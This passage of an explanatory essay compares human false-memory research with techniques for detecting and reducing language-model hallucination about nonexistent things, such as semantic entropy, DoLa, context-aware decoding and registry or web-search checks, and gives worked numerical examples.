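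They attribute it to the distinctiveness heuristic, which Israel and Schacter had used to explain the benefit of drawings. A picture of a dragon has many particular details, while one red word looks much like another. Someone who remembers no picture can therefore be fairly sure there was none, but may need less evidence to accept that a word was shown in red.

The second experiment tested whether pictures led students to set a higher criterion because they were more memorable. The results suggest that the kind of detail students expected mattered more than the strength of the memory. After three showings, students recognised red words better than pictures on the plain test (72% against 61%), but the picture test still produced far fewer errors.

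Recall-to-reject works for a language model when an invented name closely matches a real one that the model can retrieve. In Dasu and colleagues' test, models correctly handled 86% of requests that misspelled a real package name, usually by using the real package. They invented details in 94% of their replies about correctly spelled but nonexistent JavaScript packages. Such packages may have no similar real name for the model to retrieve.

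The distinctiveness heuristic doesn't require access to the original, only a reasonable idea of how much one should know. A method called Self-Familiarity, from *Zero-Resource Hallucination Prevention for Large Language Models* (2023), applies a similar idea. Before the model answers, it has to explain each concept in the question. The method then tests how well the concept can be guessed from the explanation and uses the result to judge how well the model understands it. *Zero-Resource Hallucination Prevention* reports that this outperformed other methods on four models. It may work less well on names like "Methods in Intelligent Human", because a model can write a plausible explanation from the words alone.

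### Checking an answer with another question

*Do I Really Know?* (2026) trains models to check their own answers. The model answers a question, then answers a separate verification question and uses that second answer to revise its first. The verification question must add no new information and must have the same correct answer as the original question.

These rules suit questions about real things, since a second wording may retrieve a fact that the first did not, but they work poorly for invented ones. "In what year did Methods in Intelligent Human first meet?" adds no new information, as the rules require, but it presupposes the invented conference as much as "When did it begin?" does. A useful check would have to drop that assumption, for example by asking what evidence there is that the conference took place.

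The model should also answer the verification question without seeing its first answer. Otherwise an invented date in the conversation can make the model more likely to give the same date again, so the agreement between the two answers is not evidence that the date is correct.

### Sampling several answers

Another check is to ask a model the same question many times and see whether the details agree. Interviewers do this with witnesses, on the theory that someone making up a story will struggle to repeat it.

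Different wordings of one answer should not count as disagreement. Semantic entropy deals with this by using a language model to group answers that mean the same thing, so that "1998" and "It began in 1998" go together. It then measures how widely the answers spread across the groups:

*H* = −Σ *p*_c ln *p*_c

Here *p*_c is the share of answers in group *c*. If all the answers have one meaning, *H* is 0, and it rises as the answers divide more evenly among more meanings. Suppose that a model gives ten answers to each of these questions:

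| Question | Answers | *H* |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra (10) | 0 |
| When did "Methods in Intelligent Human" begin? | 1998 (4), 2004 (3), 2011 (2), 1987 (1) | 1.28 |
| What country is Tedoso Hall in? | United States (10) | 0 |

A program that flagged every score above 1 would catch the invented founding date but miss the invented location of Tedoso Hall, which scores the same as a correct answer about Canberra. Semantic entropy cannot distinguish a consistent guess from a fact. In a real case, the models Vogel tested gave the same false answer about the seahorse emoji every time.

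Making a model less random does not make it more truthful. Omar and colleagues also ran their medical test at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most probable token, and found no significant improvement. The zero setting makes an invention more repeatable, which hides it from any check that relies on disagreement between repeated answers.

Asking several different models does not fully solve the problem either. Of Dasu and colleagues' 270 impossible requests, 33 misled at least 16 of the 17 models. Those 33 included ten of the twelve requests for nonexistent JavaScript packages, so a majority vote among these models could easily be wrong about whether such a package exists. Comparing the details might work better, because models that agree a package exists may still invent different functions for it.

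### More time to decide

Heit, Brockdorff and Lamberts controlled how long people had to judge each word. A tone sounded 200, 400, 600 or 1,100 milliseconds after the word appeared, and participants had to respond within 300 milliseconds of the tone. At the earliest tone, people accepted critical lures about as often as studied words, although they already rejected many unrelated words. With more time, they tended to accept more of the studied words and fewer of the lures.

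In a second experiment, the researchers told one group to accept the lures as well as the studied words. This group kept accepting lures at the later tones. The decline in lure acceptance in the other groups therefore seems to depend on a deliberate effort to reject lures, rather than on the lures becoming less familiar over time.

Reasoning models can also take longer before they answer, but the evidence on whether this helps is mixed. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* tested older models such as Llama 2 and found hallucinations in 18.1% of answers to prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, compared with 38.3% for vague prompts. The two kinds of prompt also differed in clarity, so this comparison probably overstates the benefit of reasoning.

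PhantomBench gives mixed evidence on whether reasoning reduces fabrication. The reasoning models it tested fabricated a great deal when a question presupposed that something existed, yet GPT-OSS 20B fabricated less at medium reasoning effort than at low effort. Dasu and colleagues also found large differences between reasoning models. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote unfounded code for 68% of the impossible requests, compared with 37% for Qwen 2.5 Coder, which is the same size and does not reason at length. But MiniMax-M3, another reasoning model, had the lowest rate of all, at 23%, and was the only model that did much better than the others on plausible nonexistent things.

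MiniMax-M3 failed to answer 28 of the 361 requests because it reached its limit of 16,384 tokens. When the researchers raised the limit to 131,072 tokens, it finished 23 of these but was still reasoning at the new limit on the other five. The researchers suggest that software should treat such a failure as a sign that the task may be impossible.

This sign would be of little use for invented names. MiniMax-M3 ran out of tokens on 17 of the 118 requests that were impossible in theory (14%) and on 8 of the 91 possible ones (9%). It ran out on only 3 of the other 152 requests, which include all those for nonexistent packages.

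People and models may differ in what the extra time lets them find. A person who hesitates over "sleep" can search for a memory of hearing it and compare this with memories of the words around it. A model has no similar record of a conference it never read about. It can still use the time to reason that a real event should have left more information, or to consider whether the name combines two real ones. But it can also write a false detail into its reasoning and build on it. Which of these a model has learned to do matters more than the number of tokens it uses.

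### Contrasting two predictions

Other methods change how the software chooses each word. It normally chooses from the model's final probabilities. Contrastive decoding compares these with a second set of probabilities and favours the words that gained most relative to the second set.

In a version called DoLa, which Yung-Sung Chuang and colleagues published in 2023, the second set comes from an earlier layer of the same model:

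score(*y*) = log *p*_final(*y*) − log *p*_early(*y*)

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Washington State. An early layer gives Seattle a probability of 0.50 and Olympia, the right answer, 0.10. The final layer gives them 0.45 and 0.40. Ordinary decoding would favour Seattle. Contrasting the two layers gives Seattle a score of −0.11 and Olympia 1.39, because Olympia's probability has quadrupled. The method considers only words that are fairly probable in the final layer, since otherwise a very unlikely word could score highest because its probability rose from almost zero.

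Chuang and colleagues reported gains of 12 to 17 percentage points for Llama models on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. These questions have true answers that the later layers can bring out. No layer contains the right country for Tedoso Hall, so contrasting layers might just replace "United States" with a less obvious made-up answer.

Subtracting the earlier layers' prediction could help if the later layers make abstaining more likely, as they tended to in Nguyen and colleagues' models. The subtraction might strengthen that tendency, but this would need a test on invented names.

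Context-aware decoding, which Weijia Shi and colleagues also published in 2023, compares the model's predictions with and without a supporting text:

score(*y*) = (1 + α) log *p*(*y* | text, question) − α log *p*(*y* | question)

Suppose a search for an invented conference returns a note saying no such event is on record. Without the note, the model gives a false date a probability of 0.80 and the start of an abstention 0.05. With the note, the probabilities become 0.50 and 0.45, so the false date is still slightly more likely. With α set to 1, the date scores −1.16 and the abstention 1.40. The software chooses the abstention because the note raised its probability so much.

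Shi and colleagues reported that the method improved a Llama model's scores by 14.3% on measures of whether summaries agreed with their source texts. The method depends on the quality of the supporting text, because it makes the model follow that text more closely even when the text is wrong.

The closest human parallel to DoLa comes from Heit and colleagues' experiments with response deadlines. People's first reaction favours any word that fits the theme, and a later process partly corrects it. DoLa is based on a similar assumption, that later layers correct an early preference for the obvious word. But people do not seem to calculate the difference between their first and second thoughts, as DoLa does with its layers. Their early reaction is also a judgement about a whole word after a fraction of a second, whereas DoLa repeats its comparison for every token. The resemblance is too loose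 to predict which errors DoLa will remove.

### Notes, registries and web search

Someone who cannot remember taking a pill can find out whether they did by counting the pills left in the packet, without having to judge their memory. Similarly, a model can check what it recalls by searching the web or looking a name up in a registry.

*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* cites results from a medical system called MedROAD V2. Checking its output by web search lowered the system's hallucination rate from roughly 10% to 3%, but responses took three to five times as long.

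Software packages are especially well suited to such checks because they have official registries. Dasu and colleagues asked models for plausible but nonexistent packages and features. Of the replies in which the models invented something, 77% contained code that tried to install, import or call something that did not exist. A program can detect many of these cases. Another 18% contained code that would run but that the model described falsely, often by attaching the invented name to ordinary real code. A registry check would not flag that code.

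A package with the recommended name can also exist but do something else. MiniMax-M2.7, another of the models, recommended a package called "pywfm" for reading files from an oscilloscope, an instrument that displays electrical signals. The registry has a package with that name, but it is an unrelated machine-learning tool from 2015. A check therefore has to compare the model's description with the package's actual description.

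Search is less reliable for rare things that do exist, which models also handle badly. Jung and Gonen point out that a search for a rare term may return a few results that don't contain enough information for the model to answer well. For example, a page might mention a small conference but not its founding date, and the model could still invent one. They also expect searches in languages other than English to find fewer pages about real things, which would make models abstain too often. In medicine and national security, privacy or safety rules may prevent a model from searching at all.

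An empty search result is weak evidence that something doesn't exist, unless a real thing of that kind would probably have left a trace online. Suppose users ask a model about 50 small, real conferences and 50 invented ones, and a search finds 80% of the real ones and none of the invented ones. Of the 60 searches that return nothing, 10 are for real conferences. A model that declared all 60 nonexistent would be wrong one time in six. It would do better to say that it found no record, which is true in all 60 cases.
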